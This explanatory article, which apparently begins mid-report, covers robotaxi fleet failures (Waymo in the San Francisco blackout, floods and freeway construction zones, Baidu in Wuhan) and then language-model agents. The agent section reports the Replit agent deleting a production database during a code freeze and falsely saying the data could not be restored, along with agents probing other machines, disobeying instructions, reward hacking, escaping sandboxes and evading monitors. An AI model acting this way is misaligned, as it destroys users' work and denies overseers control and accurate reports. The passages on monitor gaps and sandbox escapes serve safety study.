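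Cruise then paused driverless operations in all its markets and recalled 950 cars for a software update that would have kept the car stationary after the first stop. It also laid off 24% of its staff. The chief executive resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), cites a press report that Cruise paid the pedestrian more than $8 million. The company eventually ceased operations.

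### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. On the day of the blackout they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller outages.

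Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours of the blackout, until about 5 p.m. The cars' requests to remote staff then rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

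CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that 63 cars stopped in intersections. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives 63 as the minimum number of times someone had to retrieve a car manually. SFCTA's reading seems more likely, because 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. Probably more than 63 cars waited in an intersection before driving on.

The stalled cars also got in the way of the emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three cases:

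- **2:20 p.m.:** Firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews.
- **From 5:14 p.m.:** A stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- **From 5:32 p.m.:** A car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building in Chinatown. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

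At 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The city's dispatchers had a hotline for such cases, but it was also overloaded. Their 31 calls took more than two and a half hours in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. In June 2025, five calls to the same hotline had brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text, so Waymo had some warning that the hotline could fail under pressure.

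The pause came almost an hour after the surge in requests, a detection delay for the fleet as a whole. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo acted once it was clear that the power company's estimates for restoring supply had been too optimistic. Waymo let trips already under way continue so that passengers could reach their destinations. The city received most of its incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the pause, which prevented new trips but didn't move cars that were already stuck.

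### Backlog or lost mobile service

In the first days after the blackout, experts told Axios they suspected a different cause. The outage had knocked out mobile networks, so the cars may have been unable to reach the remote staff. CBS News also reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed, and that most of them parked while the rest stopped in intersections to wait for commands.

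Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests, and its filing doesn't list lost mobile service among the causes. Smith mentions that the cars may also have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo may have managed its queue badly, for example by answering requests in the wrong order. Some pictures show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and answering a blocked car's request doesn't help until the car in front has moved.

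The backlog of requests to Waymo's staff was probably the main cause of the stops. Staff could receive a surge of requests only if many cars still had a connection, and almost all the stopped cars later drove on by themselves. The long waits on the emergency hotline also suggest that Waymo was short of staff. But Waymo is the only source for most of the figures, and it hasn't said how many of the 1,593 stops had each cause. Lost service could explain some of them, especially where the network was worst.

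The distinction matters for the remedy. More staff would shorten a backlog but couldn't help a car without a signal.

### A queue for 70 helpers

As of February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines.

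A hypothetical example shows how a queue can build up. Suppose 800 cars are in a blackout, all 70 helpers are available to them, and each answer takes 30 seconds. One minute after a car receives an answer, it reaches another dark signal and requests help again.

If only a few cars are asking, each gets its answer in half a minute. But 70 helpers can give at most 140 answers a minute. Once they are all busy, the average response time, including the answer itself, is:

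response time = number of cars ÷ answers per minute − time from an answer to the next request

For 800 cars, this is 800 ÷ 140 − 1, or about 4.7 minutes. The next table shows how the wait depends on the number of cars, ignoring random variation.

| Cars in the blackout | Response time | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 minutes | 33 |
| 200 | 0.5 minutes | 67 |
| 400 | 1.9 minutes | 260 |
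| 800 | 4.7 minutes | 660 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 minutes | 1,460 |

The wait stays at half a minute until there are 210 cars. Beyond that, only 140 cars are moving, however large the fleet, and every additional car lengthens the queue. A company that watched only its response times would see hardly any change as its fleet grew from 100 cars to 200, and might conclude that it had enough staff for many more.

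The real surge was much milder than the example. Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops over 11 hours, while the 800 cars in the example would make that many in about 11 minutes. But Waymo's agents also had to serve its other cities, so fewer than 70 may have been free to help in San Francisco.

A dark traffic signal was a familiar event for a single car, which had a rehearsed response, and waiting half a minute for advice was safe enough. Waymo apparently hadn't allowed for hundreds of cars requesting advice at once. This possibility concerned the whole fleet, so no individual car could have learned it from its own experience at intersections.

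### The mass stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the internet company Baidu, stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours in cars on overpasses and elevated roads. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), the cars didn't pull over, and some stood in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides.

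Police blamed a suspected system failure, which set off the cars' safety stops, according to Caixin Global (2026). Nobody was injured, although Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of stationary robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. Human help was again scarce. The Republic describes a passenger who was told on screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually opened the door and got out.

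In San Francisco, the shock came from outside the company, and the cars stopped because they shared a limited number of helpers. In Wuhan, the fault seems to have been in the company's own system. In both cities, a response designed for one car in trouble became a hazard when many cars used it at once.

Safety figures for individual cars can hide this danger. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stops in traffic for ten minutes in every 100 hours of driving, and the stops are independent. On average, fewer than two cars are stopped at any moment, and 100 would practically never stop at once. If a shared fault instead stops all 1,000 cars together for ten minutes every 100 hours, the average per car is the same, but the cars block the city's roads.

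### Fewer questions or more people to answer them

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars ask remote staff for help less often. It can now mark a region as having lost power, so that cars there treat dark signals as part of the outage. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that these cars don't need to contact remote staff at dark signals, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should help it react sooner. For the emergency hotline, it has given dispatchers more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

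William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the San Francisco Chronicle that letting the cars drive without confirmation could have resolved the traffic jams. CBS News quotes him as saying that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service, but that regulators had required a 5G connection. He thinks that people trust robots too little to let them act alone in an emergency, and that less human interference would make the roads safer.

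The queue example supports the case for asking less. If each car waited at least 5.2 minutes after an answer before asking again, instead of one minute, the 70 helpers could keep up with all 800 cars. Cars that don't need to ask can also keep moving when the network is down, but they must receive the message that marks a region as dark before that happens.

How safe it is to drop these checks depends on how often the human agents' answers change what the car does. If the agents almost always confirmed the car's own plan, Waymo can drop most checks at little risk. If they stopped even one car in a thousand from driving into someone's path, 7,000 crossings without checks would include several dangerous ones. Neither Waymo's blog post nor its filing reports how often the answers changed the car's plan. Human advice can also be wrong. Every company that Senator Ed Markey questioned claimed that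 its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office points to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters after the blackout that remote staff exist for the moments when a car can't cope, so the federal government should make sure that there are backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure (report carried by Cyprus Mail). She also argues that the blackout wasn't unusual, since California often loses power.

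Backup staff would be expensive. In the example, keeping the response time at half a minute for 800 cars would take about 267 helpers, almost four times as many as Waymo has on duty. Most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. A company could train other employees to step in, but they would have to start within minutes, and the cars would need somewhere safe to wait until they did.

Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise collision, thinks that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators should demand evidence in advance that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could leave traffic lights out, streets blocked and the mobile network down, with many more ambulances on the road. He and Cummings both want operators to face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. San Francisco's transportation agency also asks for emergency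 plans that expand as fleets grow, and for companies to test those plans in exercises with the city.

These proposals can work together. Having cars ask for help less often suits events that engineers have already identified, such as a dark signal, and it works even when nobody is available to help. Spare staff are more useful when cars meet something they have no rule for, provided the network still works. If cars have neither a rule nor a network, one that can reach the kerb by itself before asking for help does much less harm than one that waits in an intersection.

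Koopman also suggests that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. A drill in which several hundred simulated cars requested help at once could have exposed the shortage of helpers without delaying an ambulance. The drill would have to simulate the right kind of disaster with enough cars, since ten cars would not have revealed the shortage.

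## Restrictions on Waymo after floods and freeway construction zones in 2026

Four months after the blackout, Waymo began restricting where its cars could drive because of two other hazards, floodwater and freeway lanes closed for construction. Each time, the cars later returned to service and similar incidents followed.

### Slowing for water without stopping

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The water swept the car into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

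Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to Waymo, the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and kept driving. Waymo defines the defect as a car on a faster road that "may slow but not stop" at such a flooded lane.

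The report gives no cause, but the depth of floodwater is hard to judge from the surface. AccuWeather notes that seemingly shallow water can hide stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement and fast currents. Slowing down makes sense for a puddle, but a car that slows without stopping still enters the flood. Nobody was hurt, but entering the water was an error the car could not recover from.

That same day, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. Waymo owns all the cars, so it could apply the restrictions without contacting customers. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the fix as a software update, but the report from early May lists only these restrictions and states that Waymo was still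 developing the final remedy.

On 20 May, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove the journalist Rachael Knudsen through flooded roads several times and then left her stranded. During the same period of heavy rain, another Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. The April restrictions covered only faster roads, so they may not have applied to these streets. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin because of both the incidents and forecasts of more rain.

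### Cars stuck in San Francisco

On 18 November, downtown San Francisco had 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but kept the service open. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. One stopped at an intersection with a passenger inside, and remote staff needed half an hour to get it into the right-hand lane. Another blocked traffic by standing in the lane with the least water. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. and reopened it the next day.

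These cars stood still and became obstacles, unlike the San Antonio car, which had driven on when it should have stopped. Stopping by default can protect a passenger from deeper water ahead, but on a flooded street the stopped car may block the only part of the road that others can still use.

It isn't clear how many of the cars stopped by design. Engadget describes them as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, while CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one on Bayshore Boulevard as disabled. No public evidence shows that the changes after San Antonio made the cars more likely to stop. If Waymo did make them stop sooner, fewer would drive into deep water but more would block roads, unless they could also turn round.

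Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms, starting at 4 a.m. on 23 November, the Monday before Thanksgiving. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the company cited forecasts of severe storms, unusually high tides and public safety advisories. City officials had discussed the forecast with Waymo for several days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Waymo said it would bring the service back gradually as the weather improved. Pausing early gives the company time to park its cars before they get stuck in flooded streets.

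### Construction zones in spring

Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered active construction zones.

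The report attributes the May entries into construction zones to two faults, which may have occurred separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better recognition alone wouldn't fix the second fault, because a car might detect that a lane is closed and still move into it to avoid a vehicle stopped ahead.

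A car that doesn't recognise a closure may get no useful error from entering one. The closed lane may look clear, and if the car hits nothing, its predictions about the road appear correct. The closure is an unobserved change, so people have to notice the mistake. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one such ride in May, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that police chased the car before it left the freeway.

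Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help in such cases. It began to restore freeway rides on 25 June.

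### New entries in November

Eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which draws on a Carscoops report about the recall filing. The cars had failed to identify lanes closed off with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo changed the conditions under which its cars could use freeways. Three days later, three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones.

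When California's DMV explained its order of 11 November, it said three cars, probably these, had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. It also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police drive in front of traffic to slow all lanes. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that this car briefly moved onto the hard shoulder before the officers blocked it too.

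The California DMV's order barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state, whether with passengers or for testing. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. The department will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in other states as well. Waymo had offered these trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

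On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, which was its whole driverless fleet according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy.

The other recall followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The software didn't keep following the instruction once it lost sight of the officer. When the way looked clear, the car drove off without permission and collided with a vehicle that had been out of sight. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, almost six months after the collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes,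 manual traffic control*.

### What triggered each restriction and how far it reached

The table lists the main restrictions in order.

| Date in 2026 | Trigger | Scope | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | one car swept away | faster roads at times and places with a flood risk | final remedy still pending in early May |
| From 20 April | six freeway entries in Phoenix | freeway driving, exact extent not stated | better handling of closures |
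| 19 May | seven freeway entries in the Bay Area | freeways in all markets | new software in June |
| Late May | cars in floodwater and forecasts of rain | six cities | no date announced, but some cities soon reopened |
| 6 November | eight freeway entries | some freeway conditions | wider limits within days |
| 11 November | order from the regulator | all California freeways | evidence that satisfies the DMV (pending) |
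| 17 November | California's order | freeways in all states | a remedy for closed lanes (pending) |
| 18 November | cars stuck in a storm | Bay Area | reopened the next day |
| 23 November | forecast | Bay Area | better weather (planned) |

A narrow restriction disrupts the service less, but the people who design it must know which circumstances are dangerous. Waymo tried to keep its cars out of closed lanes with the limits of 6 November, but three cars entered one anyway. A ban on all freeways requires much less knowledge, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. This is probably why the freeway restrictions widened in November. The DMV's order was still much narrower than its suspension of Cruise's whole driverless fleet in 2023. Waymo could continue operating on surface streets, where it says it provides more than half a million trips a week across its markets.

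A forecast can trigger a restriction before the first failure, but only if someone has a model of the hazard. Meteorologists can predict a storm even when the car's software can't judge the water in front of it. Roadwork schedules can serve the same purpose, and Waymo's June changes included better identification of planned construction zones, but these schedules don't include traffic breaks by the highway patrol.

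Someone also has to decide how bad a forecast must be to justify pausing service. On 18 November, Waymo expected the storm but only reduced its fleet, which probably limited the number of stuck cars but didn't prevent cars from getting stuck. A full pause before every heavy storm would prevent more incidents, but it would also stop service more often when the streets stay dry enough to drive.

### Why a pause can't show that the cars are ready

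While driverless cars stay off freeways, none can enter a closed freeway lane. A month without entries therefore shows that the ban works, but provides no evidence about the software. The same is true if Waymo suspends service before every flood. It could go years without a flood incident because no driverless car had encountered a flooded street.

Even when the cars are running, a period without incidents is weak evidence of a fix if the hazard is rare. Suppose a flood that would trap a Waymo car hits a city once every two years on average. If the company fixed nothing, there would still be a 78% chance of six months without an incident. By the rule of three, it would take six years without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Combining data from 13 similar cities would reduce this to less than six months, but only if the cars kept driving during storms.

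Test mileage has the same weakness. California requires developers of light vehicles to test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply for deployment (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a fault leads a car into a closed lane once every 500,000 freeway miles, a 50,000-mile test has about a 90% chance of missing it. A fleet that drives a million freeway miles a week would make the same mistake about twice a week.

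Waymo says it will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, and it can learn faster if they seek out construction zones instead of waiting to come across them. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need them to pass about 3,000 closures without a mistake. Ten test cars that each pass ten closures a night could do this in 30 nights. But if all the closures have the same layout of cones, the result would be weak evidence of how the cars handle a lane blocked by a patrol car.

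A specialist also has to take control before the car endangers anyone. If the specialist takes over early, engineers can't be sure what the car would have done and have to estimate it in simulation. Simulation is even more important for floods, because sending a test car into deep water on a public road would be reckless. Engineers can vary the depth and current in a simulator or build a flooded test track. They can also replay recorded entries to check whether new software avoids them. Success on those recordings is weak evidence about other closures, especially if engineers used the same recordings to design the fix. A simulator also won't contain kinds of closure that nobody thought to include.

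The recall report on the June update describes the changes to the software but gives no test results, so outsiders can't judge the evidence for lifting the restriction. The later entries don't prove the update was useless. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, but by autumn its fleet had grown and it had added freeway service in Austin. A fair comparison would need the number of closures the cars handled correctly in each period. The DMV's conditions, as CBS News reports them, specify what the cars must be able to do but not how many successful encounters would be enough.

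Waymo did not pause service when its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. It updated its software in November 2025 to prevent the violations, then filed a recall. The school district in Austin reported at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had failed, since most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place. Keeping the cars on the road revealed the problem within weeks, but it also exposed children to danger.

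A gradual return to freeways would be a reasonable compromise. After testing with specialists, Waymo could allow a few driverless cars back and check every encounter with a closure before adding more. A rare fault would take longer to appear, but fewer cars could make the same mistake before anyone reacted. On 18 May, seven cars entered construction zones before Waymo's safety committee met the next day. With a tenth as many cars on the same freeways, the expected number would have been less than one.

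### The cost of keeping the cars off the road

Waymo's own calculations from late 2025, cited by BGR, show its cars having 80% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, and 91% fewer that cause serious injury. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports an independent analysis of federal data by the Los Angeles Times, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company also put many more cars on the road.

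If the company's figures are right, pausing the whole service for long could cause more injuries than it prevents. Suppose Waymo's half a million weekly trips average 5 miles each, and human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. On these trips, human drivers would have about 10 injury crashes a week, compared with 2 for Waymo, so replacing every Waymo trip with a human-driven one would add about 8.

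The actual pauses did much less harm. Before Thanksgiving, officials were already asking people to avoid unnecessary travel, so many of the lost trips probably didn't take place at all. During the earlier freeway restriction, Waymo kept carrying passengers but took other roads, which could make trips longer (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). These detours may add some risk, because city streets generally have more crashes per mile than freeways.

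An average over all trips is also weak evidence about what happens when a car drives into a construction zone at speed. Waymo reported no collisions in any of the 24 entries in spring and autumn. Even if these were independent, 24 entries without a collision would be consistent with a true risk of up to about 12% per entry, at 95% confidence. At a risk of 5%, the autumn rate of 11 entries in 40 days would lead to about one collision every ten weeks, possibly with workers on foot. Longer trips seem worth accepting to avoid that risk until Waymo has better evidence.

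## Language-model agents: limits on tools and pauses in training

Waymo's cars handled construction zones differently only after the company installed new software. Language-model agents depend on their developers in a similar way. A *language-model agent* is a program in which a model like the one behind ChatGPT takes actions as well as writing text. It runs a command, edits a file or queries a database, then reads the result and chooses the next action.

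### What an agent keeps from a surprise

A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The first stage of training adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of the next fragment of a text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them according to rewards for completed tasks. Once the model is in service, the weights normally stay fixed, so an unexpected result changes only the *context*, the text from which the model produces its next step. The context contains the agent's instructions, its earlier actions and their results.

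Suppose an agent queries a table of 1,200 customers and gets no rows. The empty result becomes part of its context, and the agent may respond sensibly by checking whether it is connected to the right database. It can therefore adapt within a session, much as the simulated robots adjusted to reversed motors within an episode. But the next session starts with the same weights and without that result, so the lesson is lost unless the agent writes a note for later sessions, the user adds an instruction, or the developer uses the failure to train the next version.

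OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a discovery that passed from one model to another through stored text, without requiring a change to either model's weights. An OpenAI model found a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and posted it publicly on GitHub. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 later read the post while attempting the same benchmark, used the method and credited it.

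A model can also forget a lesson within a single session. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and it had to train them specifically to keep following those instructions.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission. The agent then deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. By the agent's count, the database contained records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

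Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's messages on X, where Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. The reason for the deletion is less well documented. When Lemkin asked, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results, "panicked" and run a database command without permission.

Empty results are a plausible trigger. They are an uninformative error, because they could mean that the data are missing, the query is wrong or the agent is looking in the wrong place. But the agent wrote its explanation after the deletion, and a language model can produce a convincing confession whether or not it is accurate. A log could show that a query returned nothing just before the deletion, but not that panic caused the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he then restored them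 with Replit's rollback function.

The freeze did not stop the agent because it was only part of the context, and everything else the agent had read also influenced its actions. The OpenAI model that posted its training method on GitHub had instructions to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked for submissions on GitHub. A written rule may make an action much rarer, but a small chance of breaking it at each step adds up over a long session.

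Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. This is a hard limit because an agent that can reach only a development copy can't delete production data, whatever it has concluded from an empty result. Masad also pointed to backups that restore a whole project with one click, which make a first error less likely to cause permanent loss. A third measure, a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change the code, would enforce a freeze instead of relying on the agent to obey it.

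These limits slow work down, because someone has to move each finished change to the live system. Separating the databases also doesn't help if a person approves a change for the live system without noticing that it deletes a table.

### Tests with failed tools and impossible tasks

When a tool fails during a task, an agent can stop and report the problem or look for another way to finish. Looking for another way is often useful, but it can lead the agent to exceed its permissions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task can't be completed. It asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable before they run it.

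OpenAI saw such reactions in a model built to work alone for long periods. To test a new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, a resource had disappeared, and the model began exploring other machines without a good reason. In another, every command hung, so the model tried to terminate every process it had permission to stop. The low severity of this case was partly luck, because the attempt timed out.

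OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports two tests of how models react to obstacles. In the first, each run begins just after an automatic reviewer has rejected one of the agent's actions in an office task. The agent passes if it ends the run or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a badly configured setting to get around the reviewer. Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model when it launched in September, never tried to get around the reviewer.

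The second test used the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation, some of which may have been unsolvable. Models could attempt a forbidden shortcut through the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach those systems in 56% of runs. Astra never tried, and still solved some of the tasks.

This large improvement is evidence mainly about obstacles of the same kind. OpenAI designed the shortcut test after an incident in which agents had done something similar, so the situation it tested was no longer unforeseen. Even for familiar obstacles, no attempts in 100 independent runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. The improvement also didn't carry over to the next version. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty about its own actions and tended to proceed without permission,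 according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

An agent can also go wrong because its instructions describe the world incorrectly. Anthropic told some models it was testing that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given them access. The company's preliminary view is that the models may have interpreted signs of a real connection in a way that let them keep believing the exercise was simulated. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the isolation fails and the agent can reach the internet.

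Flawed training tasks can encourage this behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed *reward hacking*, earning the reward without doing the intended work. In simulations, the model then tended to attack systems outside its task, though nobody had trained it to. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. A broken training task may therefore do more damage than a tool that breaks during deployment, because training builds the model's response into its weights.

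### Pauses in training

During 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly exceeded their permissions, in some cases on other organisations' computer systems. Both companies responded by restricting their own work. The table lists the main pauses, each of which restricted the process that produces the agents after a surprise.

| Pause in 2026 | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for resuming |
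|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first half of the year | unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | internal use of one long-horizon model | not stated | new tests, further training and monitoring of whole sessions |
| OpenAI, summer | an incident in July and signs of Astra's hacking ability | reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | two weeks | more secure research systems and wider monitoring |
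| OpenAI, until 28 August | the same | its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | longer than two weeks | new safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, summer | incidents during security tests | higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | several weeks | a working monitor, plus manual review for some environments |
| OpenAI, September | a research model gained limited internet access | training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | repairs after agents had tested the defences |

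How much each company paused depended on what it could vouch for. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped every run in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then checked the workloads one by one. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, after the largest one had restarted. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

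Anthropic had used milder restrictions before the summer. In February it saw signs of reward hacking in a training run, discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy of the weights. Few learners can undo what they have learned this completely, but the method works only if someone notices the problem and an unaffected copy exists. In April, when new training environments were arriving faster than reviewers could check them, the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that encouraged cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs.

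After its September pause, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this on 23 October and said it had barred internet access.

Pausing training, like Waymo's freeway bans, produces no evidence that a repair works, so OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences before resuming. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape their *sandboxes*, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these faults and says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

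Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

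### Monitors that stop an agent

Both companies also installed automatic restrictions that act on a single run. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the right default, but it still allows up to an hour before a pause, and an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time.

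Anthropic's monitor for security tests blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent a fatal first error, provided the monitor recognises the action as dangerous. However, checking actions one at a time can miss the danger of a sequence. OpenAI's long-horizon model took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved, so the company now monitors the whole sequence.

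OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and warns users that monitoring may interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. In software that calls the model directly, the task stops.

Too many false alarms can also make people stop trusting the monitor. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, which left the faulty environments in use for longer.

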